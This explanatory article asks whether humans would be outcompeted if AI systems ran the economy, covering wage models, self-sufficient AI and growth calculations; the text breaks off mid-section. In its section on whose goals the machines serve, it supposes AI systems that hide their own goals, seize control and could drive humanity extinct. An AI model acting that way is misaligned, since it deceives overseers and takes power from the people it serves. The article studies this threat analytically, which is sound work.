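# Would humans be outcompeted if AI systems ran the factories and the economy?

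## The argument and its premises

Some people argue that humans would be outcompeted if artificial intelligence (AI) systems ran the economy. They have in mind systems that operate robots as well as software, manage factories, mines and power stations, and make most business decisions without human approval. People would then lose their wages, they say, followed by their influence over what the economy produces, and possibly the food, land and energy they live on. Critics reply that people would still own the machines, make the laws and hold the votes, and that very cheap machine labour could make everybody rich.

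The discussion draws on economics, robotics and AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm. It is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Delegation means letting such a system make decisions that a person used to make, such as what to build, buy or charge.

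### The five premises

Writers on the subject assemble the argument in different ways, but nearly all of them use some or all of these premises:

1. AI systems with robot bodies can do nearly all work more cheaply than people can.
2. An industry of such machines can maintain and expand itself without human workers.
3. Firms and governments that delegate more to AI outcompete those that delegate less.
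4. Ownership, law and oversight (people checking what an AI system does, with the power to correct or stop it) do not keep the result tied to human interests.
5. The growth of the machine economy then competes with people for land, energy and materials.

If premise 1 is true, employers have little reason to hire people, and if premise 2 is also true, nobody needs human workers even to keep the machines running. Premise 3 explains why firms and governments would not hold back from replacing people. Premise 4 rules out the other ways people without jobs get an income or a say, such as dividends, pensions and elections. Without premise 5, people without jobs might still live comfortably on very little money, because machine-made goods would be cheap.

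The idea is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people: subordinate and well looked after. Butler expected kind treatment because machines could not reproduce without human help, which amounts to denying premise 2, but conceded that they might eventually do so, since people had an interest in building machines that could. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), thought the automatic factory had made Butler's metaphor a practical problem. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener argued that anyone who competes with slave labour accepts the conditions of slave labour, and that a pick-and-shovel labourer could not live on a wage low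 enough to undercut a steam shovel. Wiener expected machines to do the same to routine mental work, until the average person had "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Wiener took the warning to American union officials, and in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) forecast unemployment far worse than that of the 1930s depression, which did not arrive in the decades that followed. The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted premises 1 and 2 and rejected premise 4, at least for the Earth. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec expected shareholders to keep drawing dividends from fully automated companies, voters to tax those companies and pay everyone a pension from birth, and engineers to build corporate law into the machines' own motives. Moravec expected these controls to fade in space, far from voters and taxes, and competition to take over, and thought that humans who stayed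 too long on "slow Earth" might be absorbed by something faster.

### What machines would need to do without people

Butler's point about reproduction has a modern counterpart in *Self-sufficient AI*, where Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed that forecasters stop arguing over whether AGI has arrived and watch for an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems together with enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves with no human work. Capability alone is not enough, because an AI system that could run a power station would not be self-sufficient until somebody had built the robots and let it run one.

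Software alone would still depend heavily on people, who make its chips, repair the buildings that house them and supply the power. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026) is a conversation between Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra lists some of the work that machines would have to take over, including keeping the power plants going, fixing whatever broke, and eventually mining quartz, turning it into silicon and etching the silicon into chips. She and Lee disagree about how hard this is. Lee doubts that robots can match human bodies. He argues that current robots lack the sense of touch in human hands, and that a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor makes no economic sense, whereas a human body lasts for decades. He also argues that a humanoid robot would add nothing in the many workplaces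 where a simple, sturdy machine does 90% of a task and a person moves the box of parts. Lee also points to knowledge that no textbook contains. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories.

Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. She expects companies to train AI on the tasks that require the missing knowledge, since automating them would be profitable, and she expects more capable systems to work out the rest by trial and error. She also considers it plausible that AI would avoid the problem of robot hands by inventing smaller, partly biological machines. Lee concedes that sufficiently capable AI would probably overcome these obstacles, but thinks it could take decades.

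Cotra and Lee also differ on how many people a nearly automated economy would still need. Cotra asks whether a few thousand could be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee guesses tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. The number matters to the argument because tens of millions of indispensable workers could demand high pay or halt the machines by stopping work, while a few thousand could be bribed, guarded or gradually replaced.

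Automation comes in degrees, and Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, measures them by asking what would happen to a sector's output if the people in it, or the machines, were suddenly gone. In symbols (which are not hers), let *Y* be what the sector produces on a given budget with both people and AI systems at work, *A* what the AI systems would produce alone, and *H* what the people would produce alone. Her three stages are then:

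- Adequacy: *A* > 0. The machines can just about run the sector by themselves, however badly.
- Parity: *A* > *H*. Losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: *A* > *Y*. Output would go up if the people left.

Machines have not reached even adequacy in farming. Yields would probably drop by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without farmers, because tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. In chess, by contrast, computers alone would win the most games per dollar, because a human partner can at best agree with the computer about every move, and feeding the partner adds an expense.

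Cotra expects AI research and AI production to set the pace for other sectors. By AI production she means everything needed to make and run AI, including chips, chip factories, the firms that equip them, and power plants. AI would be self-sufficient once it reached adequacy across all of AI production. In April 2026 she thought AI agents had probably not reached adequacy even in research. She added that the moment they did would be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

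The stages also matter for premise 3, because between parity and supremacy a firm that keeps its people still produces more than one that dismisses them all. During that time, competition would push people out of particular tasks, perhaps most tasks, but it would give no firm a reason to dismiss its last workers until supremacy.

### What "by default" means

Proponents usually say that humans would be outcompeted *by default*, meaning that it would happen if people and firms followed their present incentives and nobody took deliberate, coordinated action to prevent it. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still expect things to go well, because they expect people to take such action.

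People who repeat the claim tend to leave out its condition. In the book *Robot* (1999), Moravec compared humans with the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He wrote that in "a completely free marketplace", robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. In the next paragraph, he noted that no such marketplace exists and that governments could use taxes to support people in high style, perhaps for a long while. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted both paragraphs in his famous magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), where he called them a textbook dystopia and said Moravec's view was that humans clearly face extinction. Moravec did think robots would eventually succeed us, but the passage about prices describes an economy without a government.

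Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. His baseline is that humans lose control even if developers solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people concerned want, and he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. He assumes that nothing more dramatic goes wrong first and that people keep voluntarily giving AI more power.

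The boundary of the default is less clear than the definition suggests. Existing taxes, property rights and elections are part of the default, and an international treaty to limit delegation is not. A new tax on robot companies is harder to classify. Moravec thought it only common sense that a population without jobs would vote itself an income, and those voters would be both following their incentives and acting together. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the default is disaster, because they classify such a tax differently. Moravec also noted that a community that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away, so a tax may work only if many places adopt it, which requires coordination.

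A conditional claim doesn't include a probability for its premises, so readers have to supply their own. If a reader gives each of the five premises an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The premises are probably not independent, since robots good enough to make premise 1 true would also make premise 2 much more likely. That raises the chance that all five hold, though never above 80%.

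### Three meanings of "outcompeted"

People who say that AI would outcompete humans may mean that humans would lose their wages, their influence or their means to live. One of these losses can happen without the others, and they rest on different premises. The table lists the premises for each loss in the usual version of the argument, where competition drives the process.

| Premise | Losing wages | Losing influence | Losing the means to live |
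|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines do nearly all work more cheaply | Needed | Needed for decision-making only | Needed |
| 2. Machine industry sustains itself | Mostly needed | Not needed | Needed |
| 3. Delegating more wins | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| 4. Ownership, law and oversight fail | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| 5. Machines compete for resources | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

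Employers will still hire a person whom a machine can outperform if the person's pay falls far enough. Under premise 1, people therefore lose their livelihood only when machine labour becomes cheaper than the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can live. Wiener made this point with his example of the steam shovel. Economists add that people might keep a comparative advantage, meaning that there may be goods they can make while giving up less of other goods than machines would. That would guarantee them something worth doing, but not enough pay to live on. Premise 2 matters because, as long as making machines takes some work that only people can do, those people have something scarce to sell, and a boom in machines would raise their pay. People who lose their wages also need not become poor. Pensioners and shareholders live without wages, and Moravec pointed to the Gulf oil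 states, where citizens lived well while foreign workers did the jobs that robots would do in a fully automated economy.

People can lose influence while they all still have jobs. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this would become technically possible long before robots could replace human hands, though he hopes people would not put up with it. By contrast, Moravec imagined an Earth full of rich, idle people whose suppliers understand them so well that they steer them like toddlers.

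This second outcome is a case of *relative disempowerment*, in which humans stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. Whether it is a catastrophe depends partly on one's values. *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), a profile by Cody Fenwick at 80,000 Hours for people choosing careers, grants that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy humans in a society that benevolent AI runs expertly, but warns that people might drift into giving up control on terms few of them would have endorsed.

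In *absolute disempowerment*, humans can no longer meet even their basic needs. This is the strongest claim and requires the most to go wrong. Machines that make labor cheap also make most goods cheap, so a small pension or a modest block of shares could pay for a good life. People would go hungry only if they had lost nearly every claim on the machines' output, or if things that machines cannot quickly make more of, such as land and energy, had become too expensive for them.

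### Whose goals the machines serve

The premises leave open what the AI systems are trying to do, and there are three quite different stories that fit them.

The AI systems may simply obey their owners, in which case the danger is that there are so few owners. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, observes that power is already very unequal but still fairly dispersed, since more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of GDP. Advanced AI could concentrate power much further, because an owner with an obedient machine workforce needs less labour from other people and so has less reason to bargain with them. It would be odd to say that humanity had been outcompeted, because some humans would have won. Premise 4 fails for everyone else, and premise 3 hardly matters.

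The AI systems may instead obey, and competition may shape what people ask of them. Jan Kulveit and co-authors, the best-known proponents of this argument, named the process gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a corporate board that tries to overrule its AI advisers and sees the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials may also no longer understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them. Meanwhile, the systems pursue measurable stand-ins for success that do not quite match what is good for people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humans could lose control this way even if every AI did exactly what its operators told it to. In this version of the argument, which depends mostly on premise 3, the owners lose control along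 with everybody else.

80,000 Hours lists the objection that advanced AI would help people solve the problem. AI might well help them foresee it, but a company whose board had been warned about the long-run dangers of delegating to AI would still face a competitor that had delegated more. The advice would have to come with some way for rivals to limit delegation together.

In the remaining story, AI systems have their own goals and hide them until people can no longer stop them. Competition may explain why people gave them the factories, but after that they would not need to win in any market. They could take resources without bidding for them, which could make premise 5 irrelevant. Premise 2 is still essential because, as Cotra argues, AI seems to need self-sufficiency before it can drive humanity extinct. Until then, killing everyone would cut off its own power and repairs. It might still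 seize control earlier and keep people alive to do the work.

Good evidence that AI agents reliably follow instructions would count heavily against the scenario in which AI pursues its own goals. It would not weaken the scenario in which a few powerful owners control the AI, and might strengthen it, because obedience makes a machine workforce useful to its owner.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

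Premise 1 is partly an engineering claim, and the evidence on that part is the cost and reliability of working robots. Economic models then show what people would earn if machines could do everything, and what must be true for pay to fall below subsistence. The evidence on premise 2 is how many people still work in the most automated factories and mines. Calculations of how fast an automated industry could grow show how large the effects would be if that number reached zero. They also bear on premise 5, because an industry that doubles quickly reaches the limits of land and energy sooner.

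Premise 3 is about behaviour. Theory can help predict when holding back is a disadvantage, experiments in which AI agents run businesses test whether delegating is profitable, and the conduct of actual firms shows how much they are willing to hand over. The evidence on premise 4 is more historical and legal, and includes what owners, voters and regulators have managed to control before and what happened to groups whose labour lost its value. The best-known pessimistic example is Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers with horses, while the citizens of the oil states kept an income without having to work for it. Surveys and forecasts touch all five premises, but they mainly cover when informed people expect the machines to be capable enough rather than who would control them.

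## Economic models of wages when machines can do all work

Economists have modelled economies in which premise 1 is true and machines can do all work. They mostly agree that the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for work, would fall towards zero, but they disagree about wages. Wages need not fall with the labour share, because a tiny share of a much larger output can still be a good income. For example, if output grew a thousandfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 0.06%, total pay would stay the same.

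In most of these models, employers compete for workers, so the hourly wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more hour of work. Wages would therefore depend on how much an extra hour of human work could still add to an economy full of machines.

### A worked example of comparative advantage

In a made-up example, an AI server can write 10 reports or 20 letters in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or 4 letters. The server is faster at both, but it gives up 2 letters for each report it writes, while the person gives up 4, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters. If the person writes 4 letters instead of 1 report, and the server gives up 2 letters to write the missing report, they produce 2 more letters in total and the same number of reports, so employing the person has some value.

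Trade guarantees people some wage, but that wage may be low, because its upper limit depends on the price of the server that could do the same work. Suppose a server writes 20 letters an hour and a person writes four. If the server costs $0.50 an hour to rent, its letters cost 2.5 cents each, and nobody will pay the person more than $0.10 for an hour's work. If the server costs $200 an hour, its letters cost $10 each, and the person can earn up to $40 an hour. The person's skill and comparative advantage are the same in both cases.

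At $0.10 an hour, an eight-hour day brings in 80 cents. Whether anyone could live on that depends on the price of necessities. If machines had made food and housing a hundred times cheaper, 80 cents would buy as much of them as $80 does now. If food still cost what it does today because farmland was scarce, the worker would starve. The example doesn't settle the price of machine time or the price of necessities, and both depend on what stays scarce.

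### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale, and he wrote the chapter for a conference volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in the United States. In his model, either people or computing power ("compute") can do each kind of work:

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

Here *X* is the amount of that work done, *L* and *Q* are the human labour and compute used to do it, and α is the amount of compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If α is 5, 100 units of compute do as much as 20 units of human labour. If α is infinite, no amount of compute can do any of the work.

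Restrepo then assumes that AGI arrives, which in the model means that α becomes finite for every kind of work, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. He includes physical work by treating *Q* as a bundle of computing and energy that can also drive machines. He also includes therapy, on the grounds that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, though α might be so high that automating it would not be worthwhile.

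Restrepo's model divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing. If its quantity stayed fixed, either growth would stop or the value of an extra unit would rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. *Supplementary work* can stay at the same quantity while the economy grows, and its price won't rise without limit. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

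Machines end up working in every bottleneck, even where people have a comparative advantage. Restrepo's chapter slides, *We Won't Be Missed*, give the example of an economy where machines make bread and people make wine. The supply of bread would grow with the supply of compute while the supply of wine stayed fixed, and wine would become so expensive that somebody would use compute to make it. In his work on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo showed only that at least one of two trading countries specialises. A very large country can make everything and still trade with a small one, and the machine economy would be the large country.

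Once machines work in every bottleneck, an hour of human work is a way to save compute. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output settles at

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C*)

where *Q* is now the economy's total compute, *C* is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. Before AGI, machines were of little use without people to work with them. Now the two contributions simply add up.

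Each person does whichever task would take the most compute to replace, and earns *A* times that amount. In the example above, an hour of letter-writing saves a fifth of a server-hour, and an hour of report-writing saves only a tenth. The person therefore writes letters and earns a fifth of the server's rental price, which is $0.10 or $40 depending on that price. Some people may keep supplementary jobs that machines never take over, but those jobs pay less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because employers would otherwise switch to machines.

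The labour share in the simplest case is *C*/(*Q* + *C*), which tends to zero because *C* depends on the number of people, while *Q* keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's AI chips and computers could perform about 10²¹ in the early 2020s and might one day perform 10⁵⁴. By these estimates, 8 billion brains had between 8,000 and 8 million times as much compute as the machines in the early 2020s, but at the upper limit they would have less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Counting all of a brain's operations overstates labour's share, because a worker's wage in this model depends on the compute needed to replace their work. A pocket calculator, for example, can do an hour of human arithmetic with a minute fraction of the operations a brain uses.

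Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and went back to producing what they used to. If that were more than they earned outside, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already uses its workers in the way that yields the most output, so their pay outside must be at least as high as their old pay.

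The proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, rather than with today's economy. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and the proof fails if the AI economy outbids them for these. Restrepo thinks the possible damage is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds in a footnote that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

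Average wages can rise while many people's pay falls. If compute is the bottleneck during the transition, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though pay in a given trade may fall for a while. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as they can. Workers who have just lost their last protected task then take a sudden pay cut, because their wage had included a premium for work no machine could do. Even total wages can fall at times in this second case.

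Wages in the basic model eventually level off, because nothing makes a unit of compute more productive. In an extension, Restrepo lets AI do scientific research too. His formula for output then implies that wages rise with technology, but the labour share still goes to zero.

### Objections to the model

In *Discussion*, a reply published with Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would benefit. They write that even if wages are higher in a fully automated economy than in one with no automation, it is unclear whether they are higher than in today's partly automated one. They cite David Autor and Thompson's finding that wages have historically fallen when automation took over mainly the most expert parts of people's jobs. This objection seems right, and the sudden wage losses in Restrepo's account of the transition are consistent with it.

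They also question the assumption of constant returns to scale, which in this model means that doubling labour and compute doubles output. Shortages of rare earth minerals or other materials could prevent that. The result would then hold only if AI found substitutes for materials, space and energy as well as for workers. The assumption may also fail for consumers, because people who become twice as rich don't buy twice as much of everything, but shift their spending towards things like healthcare, entertainment and education.

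Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because people watch sport to see humans struggle and achieve. They do not think this matters much for growth, since output could still grow without limit if machines did enough of the other work. Restrepo replies that sport and art compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that even an art form everyone considered priceless would provide rising wages for only a few people.

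Thompson and colleagues' last objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. They show that yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, in which hiring people remains cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. When they wrote, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, was 16%, against 62% for the average human, but later models have scored far above 16%. If compute were hard to expand, workers would have less to worry about for the time being, because a worker competing with a server that costs $200 an hour could earn a decent wage and still cost less.

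### How wages could fall below subsistence

The possibility that land or materials run short has a longer history in these models. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start from the equation

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

in which *K* is conventional capital such as buildings and tools, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour. Because *H* and *M* simply add up, employers do not care which of them they get. An extra machine worker immediately lowers wages, since there are now more workers for the same tools, and the owners of the tools gain exactly what the existing workers lose.

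The later effect on wages depends on whether the other inputs to production can grow as well. If investors build more tools in proportion to the new machine labour, wages may return to where they started, although workers' share of total income still goes to zero. If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, wages fall permanently and landowners collect the gains. Workers could lose out even if factories needed no land, because they would still have to compete for somewhere to live.

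Matthew Barnett made a version of this argument, with probabilities, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025). He uses a standard formula for output, *Y* = *A*·*L*ᵃ·*K*ᵇ, where *A* now stands for the level of technology, *L* for all labour, human or artificial, and *K* for capital. The wage is then *a*·*A*·*L*ᵃ⁻¹·*K*ᵇ. Since *a* is less than 1, more labour lowers wages unless growth in capital or technology offsets it.

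Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the labour force by ten and capital stays the same, wages fall by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only about 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would offset that fall. Without technological progress, labour and capital would each have to grow by a factor of 10²⁰ before the shortage of land cut wages to a hundredth of their starting level.

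In the short run, the main danger to wages is that capital won't grow as fast as the supply of AI labor. Barnett thinks this is plausible, since the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge task. But he expects AGI to speed up construction and invention, and thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years.

He is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years, he argues, would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the shortage of land and energy pushes wages down. The formula may understate the effect of that shortage because it holds land's share of income constant. Korinek and Stiglitz note that this share grows over time if the other inputs are poor substitutes for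 land, and wages would then fall faster than in the made-up example.

Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth repeatedly pushed wages down to subsistence, but wages could not stay below that level for long, because people died and labour became scarce again. With AI workers, wages could stay below subsistence, because the AIs would keep running as long as their output covered their upkeep, which might be much less than the cost of feeding a human. In Barnett's illustration, land that could have grown food holds computers instead, and a person's wages no longer buy enough to eat.

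Barnett guesses about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance that they will by 2125. These are personal judgements rather than results of the equations. He allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period when people don't trust AI with management and government. The 2125 figure is hard to reconcile with his view that technology is still far from its limits, unless AGI brings about most of the remaining progress within a century.

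The forecast is also limited to wages. Barnett says in the Epoch AI essay that he is not arguing that people would starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and expect most people to become vastly better off as their wages collapse.

### Trammell on when full automation lowers wages

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that the effect depends heavily on details people tend to overlook. He considers how output responds when labour and capital both double, and whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or whether having more machines still makes each person a little more productive. The table shows how wages change in each case as machines become plentiful.

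| If labour and capital both double, output | Machines still help people a little | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | Unclear | Fall |
| doubles | Rise | Unclear |
| more than doubles | Rise | Rise |

Wages clearly fall in only one of the six cases. In that case, which Barnett describes, machines are perfect substitutes for human workers and something like land is scarce.

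Trammell argues that if a kilowatt-hour of electricity could do a person's work, it would be worth a lot, and power companies would charge accordingly. He thinks many people forget about the shortage when they ask why anyone would pay them a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour. In the letter-writing example, the equivalent is a server that rents for $200. The argument fails if the economy has so many robots that each one adds little, as would happen if natural resources ran short. Trammell considers this a weak force because natural resources receive only a small share of the economy's income, but he makes that claim only for an economy not too far from today's.

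In the middle row, where doubling all inputs doubles output, robots that are perfect substitutes for workers can raise or lower wages. Adding them is like adding people, which need not lower pay if investors supply each worker with as many tools as before. The effect depends on how much capital it takes to build a robot. Wages rise if robots are expensive compared with the tools that help workers, because most of the new wealth then goes into tools, and fall if robots are cheap.

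He also describes a mistake he sees more often among economists, which is to assume that wages must rise if machines help people even slightly and nothing is in short supply. This assumption ignores the different uses of capital. Suppose investors can pay either for tools that people use or for factories that run without workers. If technology improves the factories much faster, investors will move their money there until workers have only the few tools still worth buying, and wages will fall towards zero. If the tools improve just as fast as the factories, wages will rise. At some rate of improvement in between, wages will stay the same.

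Barnett commented under Trammell's post that these were almost exactly his own conditions and that the two seemed to agree. They differ on how likely the conditions are. In a review of research on full automation, Trammell and Korinek also conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

### Tabarrok's case for human wages

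Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025). He points out that workers have received 50–60% of income for at least 200 years, even as machines took over nearly all the tasks of 1800. He also argues that less skilled workers have already lived through something like AGI. Their incomes rose even as population growth, cities and better communications brought tens or hundreds of millions of more capable people into their labour market.

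Commenters objected that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough pay to eat, and the letter-writing example supports them. A month later, in *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) accepted that higher wages were not guaranteed but gave other reasons to expect them. He argued that AI is not a perfect substitute for people, because a perfect substitute would have to replace the same number of workers in every job. A system that does the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists is therefore an imperfect substitute. Even college graduates are imperfect substitutes for people without degrees.

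This is a good objection to Barnett's simple formula, but wages could still be very low. The server in the example isn't a perfect substitute for people either, since it replaces ten report-writers but only five letter-writers, and yet the person may earn only $0.10 an hour. Tabarrok acknowledges that people might produce more with AI around while the price of what they produce falls by even more.

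His argument therefore relies on technology and demand. New tools have let farmers keep earning a living even though food prices have fallen sharply, whereas horses could not operate the tractors that replaced them. He also expects the owners of AI to spend their new wealth on things that people make. Google made a huge amount of research nearly free, but its users spend the money they gain on restaurants and healthcare rather than on Google.

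Tabarrok names two developments that would undermine his case. First, robots could be fairly expensive and only as intelligent as humans, so that they take jobs without making the economy much richer. Second, AI could make a new product that people cannot make but spend most of their income on, such as status goods in a virtual world.

History supports his argument less than he suggests, because no industry has yet done without human workers. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell said that capital receives only about half of the income from US computers and electronics when the whole supply chain is counted. People still build, supply and repair the machines that do the final assembly. If AI took over the supply chain as well, the steady labour share of the last two centuries would be a poor basis for predicting what came next.

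Another possibility is that people will always pay for the company of other people. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel about an experiment in which participants paid real money for an art print and valued a unique print much more if a person had made it. When they learned there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the value of the AI-made print did not change. Imas thinks many jobs may survive because of one human part, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis, but says nobody has the data to know how many.

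Trammell's central prediction is that such work will remain a small part of the economy. Singers still receive a negligible share of spending because people found new things to buy. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago who expected everyone to get their fill of horses, yoghurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. If the prediction is right, the labour share would be small, but singers would not necessarily be poor. Their fees could rise a great deal if machines could never replace them and their audience kept getting richer.

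### Who owns the machines, and who decides

In the standard versions of these models, employers pay workers what they add to output and everyone's property is safe. Imas told Patel that neither his models nor Trammell's contain any politics. The models can show how much income goes to wages, compute and land, but not who owns the compute and land.

Even in Restrepo's most reassuring result, the total of wages and land income can rise while a tenant without land goes hungry, since the "we" who own the land in his footnote may not include the tenant. Restrepo says that most income would go to the owners of compute, and suggests providing a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing the owners of land and other fixed resources, because such a tax cannot reduce the supply of those resources. They also warn that increasingly rich innovators may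 use their political influence to block redistribution. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make inequality grow without end, and see no obvious solution.

The models also leave out who holds power. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI companies could become powerful enough to change the rules under which workers get paid. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a more extreme case, in which nobody owns the AI systems and they buy resources for themselves. People benefit from trading with them at first, but the systems keep finding cheaper ways to copy themselves and eventually drive the price of land and energy beyond what most humans can afford. The human population could shrink even without starvation if many couples decided that they could not afford children.

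Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving humans permanent rights to some land and energy and forbidding them to sell those rights to AI. The ban would be necessary because AI systems could outbid other humans, and people might be too impatient to refuse. It would work only if AI systems respected human property rights.

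## Calculations of how fast an automated industry could grow

The wage models don't determine how quickly machines would multiply. If machines stayed scarce for decades, workers would have time to adjust and might earn good money in the meantime. If the machine economy doubled every year, land and energy could run short within a decade or two. Several researchers have tried to calculate the maximum growth rate, and they mostly find that an industry with no human workers could double its output in about a year, even with existing production methods, compared with decades for today's economy.

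### The von Neumann growth rate

A simple model economy has one product, a machine that makes copies of itself. In a year, $100 worth of machines produce $80 worth of new ones, while $10 worth wear out. If the owners put every new machine to work, the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, so this stock doubles in about a year. It grows by more than 70% because new machines start making machines immediately.

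This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which it can expand if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute it.

Now suppose the owners melt down half of the new machines to make cutlery. Only $40 worth remain, and $10 worth of those replace worn-out machines, so growth falls to 0.3 a year and doubling takes about 2.3 years. If the owners melted down 80%, growth would fall to 0.06 a year and doubling would take nearly 12 years.

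Damon Binder is a physicist by training and a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. His paper *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder argues that people have little reason to reinvest more today because there would be no workers to staff the extra factories, an obstacle that robots would remove.

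A real industry makes thousands of products out of one another, so the calculation needs data on which industries supply which. These data come from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Statisticians compile the tables by asking businesses what they buy and from whom, then adding up the answers. The tables list, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

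For an economy that consumes nothing and grows at a steady rate *g*, the accounts are

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of every sector's yearly output. *A* gives the materials and services that each sector uses up per dollar of output, *D* the equipment that wears out, and *B* the stock of equipment and buildings that the sector needs. In the machine example, *A* is 0, *D* is 0.125, and *B* is 1.25, because it takes $1.25 worth of machines to make $1 worth of machines a year. The equation becomes 1 = 0.125 + 1.25*g*, and *g* is 0.7 as before. With many sectors, only one mix of output lets them all keep growing at the same rate, and no other mix can sustain faster growth.

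### Binder's estimate for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder applied this equation to US government tables for 2017, with 398 sectors. He counted about $34 trillion worth of equipment and structures, including roads, water systems and public power stations. He kept the production methods of 2017 and changed only who does the work. The statistics on equipment cover only about 70 industries, so he had to assume that all sectors within an industry need the same amount of capital per dollar of output. The figures leave out land, so the calculation treats land as free.

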